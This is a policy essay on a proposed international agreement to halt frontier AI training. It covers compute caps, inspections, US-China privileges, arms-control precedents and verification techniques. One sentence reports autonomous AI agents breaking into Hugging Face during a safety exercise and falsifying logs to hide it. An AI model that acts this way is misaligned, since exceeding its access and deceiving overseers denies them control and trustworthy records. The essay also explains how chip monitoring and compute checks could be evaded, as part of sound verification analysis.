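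Article V requires any cluster with more computing power than sixteen H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, to sit in a facility that the state declares and inspectors can visit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. The drafters matched the number to the training limits. They assume that the chips use a fast, low-precision number format and run at half their top speed, which gives about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second for all sixteen. At that rate, the owner of sixteen undeclared chips could secretly train a model that requires approval (10²² operations) in 7.3 days, but would need two years to train a forbidden one (10²⁴ operations).

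A compute cap would weaken over time if researchers kept finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that pace, a model that takes 10²⁵ operations to train today could be trained within the 10²⁴ cap in about two years. Article VIII therefore restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or greatly reduce the compute needed to train them, as well as work on better AI chips and on training across scattered sites. States could not fund, host, publish or teach research on the prohibited list. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. The drafters say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but accept it here because the cap would fail without it.

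### A year in three laboratories

Suppose one laboratory in California has computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, one in Hangzhou has 10,000 and one in London has 2,000. All three governments have joined.

On the first day, each laboratory stops any run that would pass 10²⁴ operations and ends its prohibited research. Within 120 days, each government sends the CTB a register of its clusters, with the location, type and number of the chips, and updates it at least every 90 days. The Californian data centre stays where it is, under the same owner. The London laboratory may have to move the forty chips it keeps in an office to a monitored data centre and use them remotely. Any later move requires 14 days' notice and approval, and broken chips count as working until the CTB certifies their destruction.

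Inspectors then stay and may install cameras and measure power, heat and network traffic. The operator may also have to declare what the chips are doing. If the CTB decides that its methods can't rule out forbidden training at a site, the chips there must be turned off, and inspectors check that they stay off.

In June all three laboratories want to train a model for translating legal documents, using 5 × 10²² operations. Each hands over its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute. CTB staff examine the data under supervision and may not take any of it away. An American and a Chinese inspector check in person that the code uses only approved techniques, and both must agree in writing before training starts. At the speed in the earlier example, the run would take the London laboratory about 17 hours, the one in Hangzhou three and a half hours and the one in California 21 minutes.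 The big clusters would spend almost the whole year running existing models for customers.

American and Chinese officials may also interview engineers who once worked on forbidden topics, while each engineer's own government observes to prevent misconduct. Both countries may place auditors inside organisations that used to do AI research, including all three laboratories.

In October informants report a hidden cluster near each laboratory. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, decides by consensus whether to send inspectors. If the council agrees to search the London site, Britain must open it within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. Britain has no vote, while the United States and China can each block a search of the site on their own territory, in California and Hangzhou respectively.

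### How inspectors would find cheating

New chips would be fairly easy to follow, because the supply chain is narrow. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90 per cent of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine the process depends on. Inspectors could count chips as they leave the factory and track them to a declared data centre.

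Chips that companies have already bought are a harder problem. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. Yet at the speed assumed earlier, 1,000 chips reach the banned 10²⁴ operations in 29 days, and 100 chips do so in about nine and a half months. Satellites and power records might therefore miss clusters large enough to break the ban. To find these, inspectors would depend on sales records, technicians who know who has been building what, and informants.

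Once inspectors have found the chips, they have to learn what the chips are doing. One method resembles nuclear bookkeeping. The operator declares every job, and the CTB reruns declared jobs to check the declarations. Suppose a site with 1,000 chips runs for a day, which makes 24,000 chip-hours, and the declared jobs account for 20,000. The other 4,000 chip-hours are enough for about 6 × 10²¹ operations, a little over half the threshold at which a run requires approval. As with missing plutonium, the arithmetic can't show whether the chips were idle or used for something else.

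Another method is for the operator to connect the chips with slow cables. Training a large model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished one does, so chips connected this way can still serve customers but can't train together effectively. This works for the training methods of 2025, but research on training across slow connections could undermine it, which is one reason the agreement would ban that research.

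Remote monitoring does not yet work well enough to replace inspectors on site. Current chips probably have security flaws that would let an owner evade it. Scher and colleagues, drawing on work by Onni Aarne and others, expect that built-in chip controls able to withstand a capable state would take two to five years to develop. Manufacturers would then need more time to produce the new chips, although Scher and colleagues hope that retrofitting old ones might take only a year or two. Until then, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips, or the chips would have to be switched off.

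Telling dangerous uses of a finished model from harmless ones is harder still, and the drafters don't know how difficult it would be. They could largely set the problem aside because they judged that the models of August 2025 were not obviously capable enough to speed up the creation of superintelligence just by running, though they warned that delay would weaken this assumption. Running models have since caused other serious trouble. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 autonomous agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A cap on training wouldn't have stopped models that already existed, and an inspector who relied on those logs would have learned little.

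Forbidden research leaves less physical evidence than forbidden training, so the checks focus on people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. Officials could interview many of them and notice if several vanished from public work at once. Article X also cancels secrecy contracts that would silence whistleblowers, forbids retaliation against them, and has states offer asylum to them and their families. These protections would probably help less in a country that controls who may leave. The drafters concede that a few researchers working on a new method with ordinary computers might escape notice.

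Challenge inspections are the final check, for undeclared or suspected sites. Each party would have to accept up to 20 a year. They could catch a hidden data centre that the routine system missed, so it matters a good deal who can order one and who can refuse.

### Where the rules stop being identical

The same text binds every party, but it gives the United States and China some powers that it gives to nobody else.

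| Subject, with article | Rule | Same for every party? |
|---|---|---|
| Training caps, chip registers, research bans (IV, V, VIII) | Every party obeys the same limits | Yes |
| Medium-sized training runs (IV) | American and Chinese inspectors approve runs everywhere | No |
| Buying AI chips (VI) | Parties can normally expect approval | Yes |
| Buying chipmaking equipment (VI) | The Executive Council must agree by consensus | No |
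| Monitoring of sensitive sites (VII) | The CTB may use less intrusive methods | Yes on paper |
| Interviews and auditors (IX) | The United States and China supply them | No |
| Challenge inspections (X) | Any party may ask, and the council must agree by consensus | No |
| Information from inspections (X) | The United States and China receive all of it | No |
| Budget (III) | Council members pay | No, to the leaders' cost |
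| Changing the agreement (XIV) | The council decides, and others may make suggestions | No |
| Leaving (XV) | A state gives a year's notice and surrenders or disables its large clusters | Yes on paper |

The limits answer the exemption complaint about as well as written rules can. American and Brazilian companies would face the same restrictions on training, and the caps would halt the leading states' most ambitious projects. The leading states would also be subject to routine inspection. A Chinese inspector could block a training run in California, a power far beyond anything the United States offered the IAEA in 1967.

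Each leader can veto a challenge inspection of its own territory. If China gathered intelligence on a hidden American data centre and asked for inspectors, the United States could refuse, and Article X provides no way to override the refusal. A council member could probably also block a ruling on its own violations, since the council needs consensus to act. Each leader could also veto searches in other countries it wanted to protect, as the United States might for a site in London, so a state with no friend on the council would have the least protection.

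Requiring consensus would help protect smaller states from harassment by one great power, because neither the United States nor China could order a search of, say, an Indian laboratory without persuading its main rival that the suspicion was serious. It would do nothing to address smaller states' concerns that the leaders are cheating.

The rivalry also limits what either leader could gain from its veto. Both would run their own intelligence efforts to check compliance, and either could leave the agreement. Article XII lets any party act against a state that is credibly trying to build superintelligence, first with measures such as sanctions and, as a last resort, with sabotage or military force. The article would allow Britain or Brazil to act against an American data centre, but very few countries could realistically consider it. The threat therefore mainly restrains the weaker parties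 and the two leaders in their dealings with each other.

Article VII adds a less obvious inequality by letting the CTB use more automated methods and send fewer foreign inspectors where national security is at stake. Any party may benefit, but a state with many military and intelligence data centres benefits most. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that different treatment could damage the agreement if others see it as unfair. The clause is milder than the security exclusion in the nuclear-weapon states' voluntary offers because it keeps sensitive sites under some form of verification.

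Export controls fall mainly on states outside the agreement. Sellers would have to assume that the CTB will refuse any sale of AI chips or chipmaking equipment to these states, and Article I allows only parties to own large clusters. The drafters intend these restrictions as a reason to join. Non-parties could still rent computing power from monitored data centres in member states, though the drafters mention ending that access as a possible further step. A state that stays out could also face action under Article XII, although it never consented to the rules. A government can escape most of the export controls by signing, whereas a non-nuclear-weapon state that signs the NPT stays in the lower class permanently.

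Chipmaking equipment is the exception, since even a member needs the consent of both Washington and Beijing to buy it. Scher and colleagues give the practical reason that a chip wears out or goes out of date within a few years, but a factory produces chips for many years, and a state might join, build an industry and then leave. The rule covers transfers inside a country as well as between countries, so China could stop a new machine from reaching a factory in Arizona. The supply complaint still applies, because each leader can veto any other state's attempt to build a chip industry, including the other leader's.

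The budget is the only inequality that clearly favours the other states, since the council's members pay for it. But the council also appoints the head of the CTB and can dismiss them, so the inspectors would depend on the two leading AI states for both money and jobs.

### The same limits with a different council

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* is an earlier version that accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues that superintelligence built with anything like current techniques would cause human extinction. It has the same caps on training and the same rule for clusters of more than sixteen chips, but it assigns the work to a new body, the International Superintelligence Agency, and divides power very differently from the later draft.

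| | Earlier treaty draft | November 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Executive council | 15 states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected by region | The United States and China at first, with others possible later |
| Challenge inspection | A majority of the council approves it | Every council member must agree |
| Medium-sized training run | The agency reviews it, and 30 days' silence counts as approval unless the agency extends its review | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it in writing |
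| Information about declared runs | The agency keeps it, unless it finds a violation and informs all parties | The CTB shares it with the United States and China |
| Annual vote for every party | Yes, in a conference that sets policy and elects council members | No |
| Budget | All parties pay, on a scale derived from the UN's | Council members pay |

With all fifteen members present, eight votes would be enough to send inspectors to a suspected American site. The United States could not block the inspection, even with the support of the other four permanent members. This comes much closer to identical inspection. It also partly answers the complaint about rule-making, though five states would still hold permanent seats.

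Both drafts contain the same limits, so the American and Chinese privileges in the November version follow from a judgement about what the two governments would accept, not from the technology. Scher and colleagues argue that decision-making should reflect geopolitical realities and that an agreement is easier to adapt when few parties must approve changes. The notes to the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* draft had already conceded that states might not trust a central agency with so much authority, or might suspect its most powerful members of controlling it.

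The choice between the drafts therefore depends on whether the leaders would accept majority votes. The Soviet Union's refusal of safeguards in 1967 suggests that making a treaty fairer can drive away a state whose signature it needs. But that treaty set no limits on the Soviet Union that were worth checking. Under an AI halt, China and the United States would each have a strong interest in inspecting the other's territory, and might accept inspections at home in return.

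A small change would bring the November agreement closer to equal inspection. A council member could lose its vote when the suspected site is on its own territory. Because the council has only two members, China could then order a search of an American site by itself, and the United States could do the same in China, up to the limit of 20 a year. Both governments might find that hard to accept, but under the agreement as it stands, Britain would have to accept searches that it can't veto.

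### What governments and laboratories had accepted by late 2026

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement describes a gradual way to reach it. The United States and China would first promise jointly not to use AI for purposes such as attacking critical infrastructure, and each would track the chips on its own territory. They would then set up secure channels between senior officials, tell each other about major training runs in advance, and only later negotiate limits that both could verify. By late November 2026 the two governments had taken some of the early diplomatic steps but none that capped training.

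At a summit in Washington in September they agreed to hold talks on AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, relayed the White House's statement that the dialogue would meet by November. The Chinese foreign ministry confirmed both parts, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

The channel would need domestic rules on reporting incidents before it could be of much use. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that each government must first require its large companies to report serious incidents, and that the two must then agree on how serious an incident has to be before one warns the other. Such reports would also be useful to a future inspectorate, but they would cover accidents, not the training of new models. Chris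 McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the modest results of September might already be close to the most that relations between the two countries would allow.

*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), an 11 November report by the Russian state agency Sputnik, quoted US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the dialogue now existed and that the two sides were establishing the channel. He also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange could help the two governments agree on what a test should look for, though it falls well short of letting each side test the other's models.

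When Xi and Trump met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump, on the same visit, opposed global rules that might constrain AI. The next day he told reporters in Washington that he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) noted that nobody had announced what the guardrails would be, how they would apply or when the two sides would negotiate them.

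The most definite result concerned weapons. Bessent said the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The rule is worded the same for both sides, but it governs the use of AI, not its development, and Bessent described no inspections to check compliance. It is unclear whether the dialogue also held a separate session in November. The leaders expect to meet again in Miami in December.

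The United States and China were moving away from the MIRI agreement's terms on chips, under which members could normally expect approval to buy them. On 16 November the American Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. Bessent said the H200, which AsiaOne calls Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence. He argued that the best defence against dangerous Chinese models was for American laboratories to keep their lead. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected to the new rules. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* counted chips and export controls among the big disputes that remained after the meeting.

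American officials could reasonably reply that China has accepted no limits, so it isn't entitled to a member's privileges. The MIRI draft would also deny chips to any state outside the agreement. But the United States hasn't accepted those limits either, and it restricts China's chip supply while its own laboratories keep training models.

Trump's "the two of us" also fits the MIRI council of two better than it fits China's stated position. Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, called the dialogue an important pathway for governing AI but wanted the United Nations to have the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. A council of two would give Beijing a veto over everyone's rules, and Beijing would then have to defend to other countries the kind of closed club its newspapers condemned in September.

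Some American laboratories have gone further than the governments in one respect, by agreeing to let outside evaluators work on their premises, as the auditors in Article IX would. But the American and Chinese governments would supply those auditors under a treaty, whereas a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can ask them to leave. Evaluators in a Californian laboratory can report what they find, but while the United States and China have no common cap on training, they can't certify that the company is keeping to a limit its Chinese competitors also obey.

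## Whether identical inspections are an equal burden

Under the MIRI agreement, inspectors would count chips and monitor training in California by the same rules as in Hangzhou. The same inspection could still burden one country more than the other. Inspections take money and machine time, and they can expose trade secrets or military work. In a closed political system, they can also reveal things the government hides from its own people.

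### Who would bear which cost

The inspectors' wages would be the smallest part of the burden. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which inspects chemical plants worldwide, had a budget of $55 million in 2001, according to Jonathan Tucker in *The Chemical Weapons Convention*. That would buy fewer than 1,800 H100 AI chips at 2025 prices.

Lost machine time could cost more. A laboratory with 100,000 H100s owns about $3.1 billion worth of chips at that price. If they last four years, each day that an inspection idles them all wastes about $2 million. A laboratory with 2,000 chips would lose about $43,000 a day, the same share of its chips' value. Inspections allocated by number of chips would therefore fall mostly on the country that has the most. That is very probably the United States, since Anthropic claims that democracies have a substantial lead in compute,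 and American export controls aim to preserve that lead. Small laboratories would suffer more from costs that don't grow with size, such as lawyers, translators and staff to escort the inspectors.

Trade secrets are worth far more than idle chips. A thief could copy a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model, and use them at once. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts weights, algorithms and training data among the industry's highly sensitive information. During a halt, a recipe for a very large training run would have little use, because the agreement would ban such runs. But a method for getting more capability out of 10²⁴ operations would become more valuable, because nobody could use more chips instead.

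American laboratories would probably lose more from identical inspections than Chinese ones would. A company that publishes its weights, as DeepSeek does, has already made public much of what an inspector could copy. But if the best American and Chinese models really are only 2.7 per cent apart, each side must know things the other would like to learn.

The harm from exposing military and intelligence secrets is harder to compare between states. Suppose an American intelligence agency and the Chinese army each own a data centre full of AI chips. To rule out forbidden training, an inspector has to learn how much computing goes on there and when, and a burst of activity during a crisis would itself be informative. The state whose forces rely more on AI would lose more, but outsiders can't easily tell which state that is. Baker and colleagues note that in past arms control, governments worried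 more about leaks that endangered their security than about leaks of trade secrets. So the security losses might decide whether either government signs, even if the commercial losses are larger in money.

Identical inspections would cost China more secrecy than the United States, because more is already public about American AI. American companies publish accounts, local newspapers report on new data centres, and engineers change jobs and talk about their work. A Chinese inspector in California would mostly confirm what Beijing could have read. An American inspector who spent a year at a Chinese data centre, or interviewed its engineers, would learn things that foreigners can now hardly find out.

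The two burdens can't be measured in a common unit, so nobody can show that they are equal. Each government would have to judge whether what it learned was worth what it gave away.

### The espionage objection

An inspector can't confirm that a data centre is obeying a limit without learning something about what its chips are doing. The more certain the inspector has to be, the more they need to see, and an inspector who works for a rival government can report all of it home. American critics conclude that admitting Chinese inspectors would give China commercial and intelligence secrets that it now has to get by spying. Chinese critics can make the same objection to American inspectors in Hangzhou.

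The MIRI agreement gives both groups some reason to worry. The code that officials check before a medium-sized training run should reveal little that is new, since it may use only approved techniques. Interviews are riskier, because an interviewer has to understand a forbidden method to judge whether an engineer has stopped working on it, and may understand it better after each interview. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) warns that someone could use verification mechanisms to do harm, and that research on verification could guide evaders.

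Washington would learn a good deal from the register of chips even before inspectors arrived, including about any chips that Chinese companies had obtained in breach of American export controls. Beijing could reasonably ask for an amnesty before handing over the register. American inspectors might also learn how Chinese laboratories build strong models with fewer chips.

Supporters of inspection can reply that both countries already spy on each other's companies, and that an escorted official whose name the host knows would be a less useful spy than a hacker or a bribed employee. This is fairly convincing for model weights, because an inspector would need a storage device to take them, and guards could find it. It is less convincing for ideas, since an expert who has read the code once can remember a clever method.

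### What leaks would do to the capability gap

If the espionage objection is right, it weakens the cartel charge. Suppose American laboratories know 100 useful things that Chinese ones don't, Chinese laboratories know 40 that American ones don't, and each country's inspectors learn a tenth of the other's secrets. China learns 10 things and the United States learns 4, so the American advantage shrinks from 60 to 54. Whenever secrets leak at similar rates in both directions, the side with more valuable secrets loses part of its lead.

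Members of an ordinary cartel show one another their sales records but not their trade secrets. A leading state that wanted a halt only to protect its lead would be reluctant to let a rival's experts near its code. If the United States accepted Chinese inspectors, it would be risking its advantage for the sake of the halt, which would be fairly good evidence against the complaint about its motive.

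But the gap narrows only between countries that inspect each other. Under the MIRI agreement, Brazil would open its laboratories to American and Chinese officials and learn nothing about theirs.

| Who sees the secrets | Gap between the United States and China | Gap between those two and everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese inspectors | Narrows | Stays or widens |
| Inspectors recruited from all parties | Narrows | Narrows a little |
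| Nobody, because the checks reveal only whether a laboratory complied | Unchanged | Unchanged |

If all the inspectors came from the two leading AI states, the halt could look more like a cartel than it would with no inspectors, because the two would share some of their knowledge with each other and keep everyone else out. Recruiting inspectors from all parties would treat countries such as Brazil better, but it would also spread knowledge of dangerous methods to more governments, which the halt is supposed to prevent.

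Inspections that revealed only whether a state was complying would largely answer the espionage objection. But a leading state's acceptance of them would no longer be evidence of its motives, because a state that gives up nothing by accepting inspection might still be protecting its lead.

### American and Soviet inspectors, 1988 to 2001

Rival powers have accepted intrusive inspections before. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev signed in December 1987, banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Both countries had the same limits and inspection rights. Documents from the negotiations, published by the National Security Archive (2019), show that the Soviet side made most of the proposals for even more intrusive inspections. So a closed state isn't always the one that resists inspection,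 although Gorbachev was opening up his country in ways that have no counterpart in China today.

Inspectors first visited every site that the other side had declared. They watched the missiles being destroyed and checked that each site had stopped handling them. Each side could also make 20 short-notice visits a year at first, then 15, and finally 10. The On-Site Inspection Agency's *INF Treaty On-Site Inspections* (1994), an American status report, gives the counts to June 1994. The table leaves out the permanent monitoring of two factories.

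| Type of inspection | By Americans at Soviet sites | By Soviets and Russians at American sites |
|---|---|---|
| Opening check of declared sites | 117 | 34 |
| Destruction of missiles | 137 | 109 |
| Short-notice visits | 105 | 105 |
| Check that a site had closed | 100 | 27 |
| Total | 459 | 275 |

The Soviet Union had declared 133 facilities and the United States 31, according to the State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001). The rule that inspectors visit every declared site therefore led to more than three times as many opening checks on the Soviet side. The equal quota of short-notice visits was a greater burden on the United States because it had fewer sites. The quota came to about 3.4 visits for each American site and 0.8 for each Soviet one. The MIRI agreement would have both effects. Its routine inspections would take place where the chips are, so they would fall mostly on the leaders,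 while its limit of 20 challenge inspections a year would be a light burden for the United States and a heavy one for Britain.

The two sides also used their equal inspection rights to different extents. *INF Commemoration* (Steiner, 2001), the remarks of an American ambassador, counts 540 inspections by the United States and 311 by the other parties over all thirteen years. (The State Department's figures are 851 and 540, but 851 is the sum of Steiner's two numbers, so someone probably mistook the total for the American share.) Together with the 1994 table, Steiner's totals imply that the United States made about 81 inspections after June 1994, roughly the 80 short-notice visits it had left, while the other side made about 36.

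START, a later treaty on long-range nuclear weapons, also gave Russia the right to station monitors at an American plant, but Russia had not done so by 2001, according to the Arms Control Association's *Officials Mark End of INF Treaty Inspections* (2001). Lack of money is a likely reason. A right to inspect is of little use to a government that can't afford inspectors, and few governments employ people who could audit an AI data centre.

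The permanent monitoring began in July 1988 at Votkinsk in the Soviet Union and Magna in Utah. Each country could keep up to 30 inspectors at the other's factory around the clock for as long as thirteen years. The inspectors patrolled the perimeter and checked vehicles large enough to carry a banned missile, but they could not enter the plant, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

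Votkinsk was a closed city of 100,000 people. Its factory still made the SS-25, a modern missile that the INF Treaty allowed but whose first stage looked much like that of the banned SS-20. American inspectors used imaging equipment to measure missiles inside railcars, and eight times a year they could have a canister opened. This was a considerable loss of secrecy for a closed city. The Moscow Times' *How 2 Cold War Foes Implemented the INF Treaty* reports that the Soviet Defence Ministry hurriedly hired young language graduates to help manage the Americans.

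The Magna plant had made rocket motors for the American Pershing II missile until 1987, and the United States offered it for inspection to make the arrangement reciprocal. The Soviet Union let its rival look at one of its newest missiles, while the United States opened a plant that had stopped making the Pershing motors. The Soviet government accepted this, presumably because it thought the removal of American missiles from Europe was worth the unequal burden. Governments can evidently accept such a burden if they gain enough from the agreement.

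Soviet inspectors also went to Belgium, Britain, Italy, the Netherlands and West Germany, because these American allies had American missiles on their soil. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that the two powers needed these countries' consent, although only the United States and the Soviet Union were parties to the treaty. The London laboratory in the earlier example would be in a similar position, since it would admit inspectors from two powers while Britain had little say over them.

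The INF inspectors had a narrower task than AI inspectors would have. Their inspections covered listed sites, and the CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* admits that they could not guarantee the Soviets had no missile hidden elsewhere. An AI halt would have to deal with hidden clusters. An inspector at Votkinsk could also tell an SS-25 from an SS-20 by its length, without learning how to build either, whereas no test that simple distinguishes forbidden training from lawful work on the same chips.

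### Checking compliance without seeing the contents

The oldest way to protect secrets during an inspection is managed access, in which the host and the inspectors agree on what the inspectors may see, and the host locks or covers the rest. This needs no new technology, but the host can hide too much. Tucker found that governments were restricting access to chemical plants and their records so much that inspectors couldn't get the data they needed. Hosts had also won the right to copy everything in the inspectors' notebooks, laptops and cameras. American officials drew the boundaries of plant sites so narrowly that inspectors couldn't verify the absence of banned chemicals.

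Attestation by the chip would depend less on the host. The manufacturer stores a secret key in each chip. When a program starts, the chip computes a short fingerprint of its code and signs it with the key. The inspector compares that fingerprint with the fingerprint of the code they approved. If the two match, the approved program ran, and the inspector does not have to see the model or its data.

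Companies already sell services of this kind. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes one from Microsoft, with a publicly verifiable policy on which models and software versions may run. That may satisfy a customer who trusts the chip's maker, but the Chinese government has much less reason to trust a signature from a chip that an American company designed. Anyone who extracted the chip's key could also forge signatures. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says the method still needs research and development before governments could rely on it for AI chips.

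*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record fingerprints of the data that pass in and out of a cluster, without relying on any processor that both sides must trust. This gives inspectors raw evidence of what the cluster did, but they would still have to work out whether that was lawful. The method doesn't address undeclared clusters.

A cryptographic technique called a zero-knowledge proof could in principle show that a training run stayed below 10²⁴ operations without revealing anything else. With present methods, producing such a proof takes far more computing than the training itself, so it isn't practical for a large run.

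Inspectors can save computation by rerunning only samples of the work. The laboratory saves a fingerprint of its work at regular intervals, so that it can't alter the record later, and inspectors rerun some intervals chosen at random. If the laboratory faked 5 per cent of them, the chance that sixty reruns would include at least one fake is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95 per cent. A longer run doesn't need a larger sample. But a rerun uses the laboratory's code, data and unfinished weights, so it has to take place in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, call such shared infrastructure "a tall order". Baker and colleagues say that building it is an open problem, as is catching data designed to fool the reruns.

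Reruns also test only the work that a laboratory declares. To find undeclared work, inspectors need to estimate independently how much work the chips did in total, and they could use power consumption to do so. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured how much hidden work a power reading could miss on one type of Nvidia chip. In the worst case it was 116 per cent of the machine's declared capacity, so the reading ruled out almost nothing. Under the strictest conditions, which included letting inspectors rerun the declared work, the figure fell to 5.9 per cent.

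At the chip speeds in the earlier example, 5.9 per cent of a year's work comes to 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations for a laboratory with 2,000 chips and 7 × 10²⁵ for one with 100,000. The ban starts at 10²⁴ operations for both. To be equally sure that neither had broken it, inspectors would need measurements fifty times as precise at the larger laboratory. A single standard of proof would therefore require inspecting the leaders most closely.

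Most of these methods are not ready. Baker and colleagues expect on-chip and external monitoring devices to remain open to evasion until research advances substantially, while interviews and whistleblower programmes could start with relatively little preparation. A treaty signed soon would therefore have to rely heavily on interviews and physical access to data centres, which expose the most information. Operators of small clusters might face these methods for longer, because Baker and colleagues designed their approach for thousands of chips running for months, whereas the MIRI rules start to apply just above sixteen chips.

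Researchers have paid more attention to whether the checks would work than to who would tolerate them. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to track chips and inspect data centres, explicitly leaves out legal, commercial and sovereignty problems.

### How an American law restored an exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since April 1997, lets any party demand a challenge inspection of any site in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the OPCW's executive council vote within twelve hours to stop it, so no country can veto an inspection of its own sites. In 1998, however, Congress gave the US president the power to refuse inspections of American sites.

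Section 307 of the U.S. *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* lets the president deny a request to inspect any American facility, whether for a routine or a challenge inspection, if he judges that the visit could endanger national security. His use of this power must be "consistent with the objective of eliminating chemical weapons", but the section names nobody who could overrule him. The clause is still in the U.S. Code. Section 304 forbids sending any sample collected in the United States to a laboratory abroad.

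Other parts of the Act protect companies without necessarily blocking inspectors. An owner may refuse entry for any reason, and the government must then get a warrant. For a challenge inspection, it has to show a judge probable cause that someone has broken the law. An FBI agent accompanies every team. A company that loses trade secrets through an inspection can sue the American government, and once the company has made an initial case, the government has to disprove it. If the government is liable for an inspector's conduct, the inspector faces at least ten years of sanctions. An AI treaty could copy the compensation scheme without weakening verification much, though the threat of sanctions might make inspectors timid.

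Before the Act passed, Amy Smithson argued in *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* (Issues in Science and Technology) that the refusal clause directly contradicted the duty to accept challenge inspections. She expected other countries to exploit it. Three years later, Tucker wrote that the American exemptions created "a separate set of rules for the United States" and reported that India and Russia had taken steps to duplicate them. Besides the exemptions for refusals and samples, he listed a third, which sharply limited the number of American plants subject to declaration and routine inspection.

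Delay made the burden even more unequal. The United States declared its chemical plants three years late, partly because Congress was slow to pass the necessary law, and European companies received most of the inspections in the meantime. In 1999 the European governments refused to accept any more inspections until the United States complied.

One defence of the Act is that the Clinton administration accepted it as part of a deal with Senate leaders to secure ratification, and without the exemptions the United States might have stayed outside the convention. Another is that no party requested a challenge inspection in the first four years, so by 2001 no president had had a chance to refuse one. Tucker still thought the exemptions did harm, because if Iran, for example, refused inspectors on the same grounds, Washington would be in a weak position to criticise it.

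A similar clause in an American law on AI could undo the fairest feature of MIRI's earlier treaty draft, because the president could keep out inspectors whom the council had voted to send to an American data centre. China would hardly need a statute to do the same, since its government controls the courts and the press and can turn inspectors away without publishing a rule that allows it. The American exemption was at least public, which also made it easier for India and Russia to start copying it.

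## What identical limits do to the capability gap

Suppose every government kept to an AI treaty, no parliament added exemptions, and inspectors entered American and Chinese laboratories on the same terms. Bellamy's institute would still begin the halt about six months behind OpenAI and Anthropic. Whether it stayed behind would depend on what the common limit covered.

### New training and existing holdings

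A limit on new training restricts future runs but doesn't reduce what the parties already have, just as a ban on producing bomb material leaves existing stocks in place. The important holdings in AI are trained models, chips and know-how.

The MIRI draft caps new training runs at 10²⁴ operations but lets companies go on using older models above the cap. Scher and colleagues reason that nobody could stop people from using many of these models, because developers have already published the weights. That reason doesn't apply to the strongest American models, whose owners keep the weights secret and could switch the models off.

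The draft narrows the gap in know-how a little. A run above 10²² operations may use only methods on the CTB's approved list, so a laboratory with a secret method must disclose it to the CTB or do without it in those runs.

The present distribution of chips among countries is more likely to last. The Executive Council may limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, leaving room to replace old ones and for "modest expansion". If every country only replaced the chips it had, the distribution would not change. According to a Federal Reserve analysis of October 2025 cited by Just Security, the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China had 14 per cent. A coalition member could normally buy more chips, but under a production limit it would have to outbid the leaders for them.

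### A worked example

These figures are illustrative. State A's best model took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, B's took 4 × 10²⁴ (roughly the estimate for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1), and C's took 10²³. A has 100,000 AI chips, B has 10,000 and C has 2,000, like the three laboratories in the earlier example.

| Rule for all three states | A's best model | B's best model | C's best model | A's ratio to B | A's ratio to C |
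|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No halt yet | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ | 10²³ | 125 to 1 | 5,000 to 1 |
| New runs capped at 10²⁴, old models kept | 5 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁴ | up to 10²⁴ | 125 to 1 | down to 500 to 1 |
| New runs capped at 10²⁷, old models kept | up to 10²⁷ | up to 10²⁷ | up to 10²⁷ | 1 to 1 if B reaches the cap | 1 to 1 if C reaches the cap |
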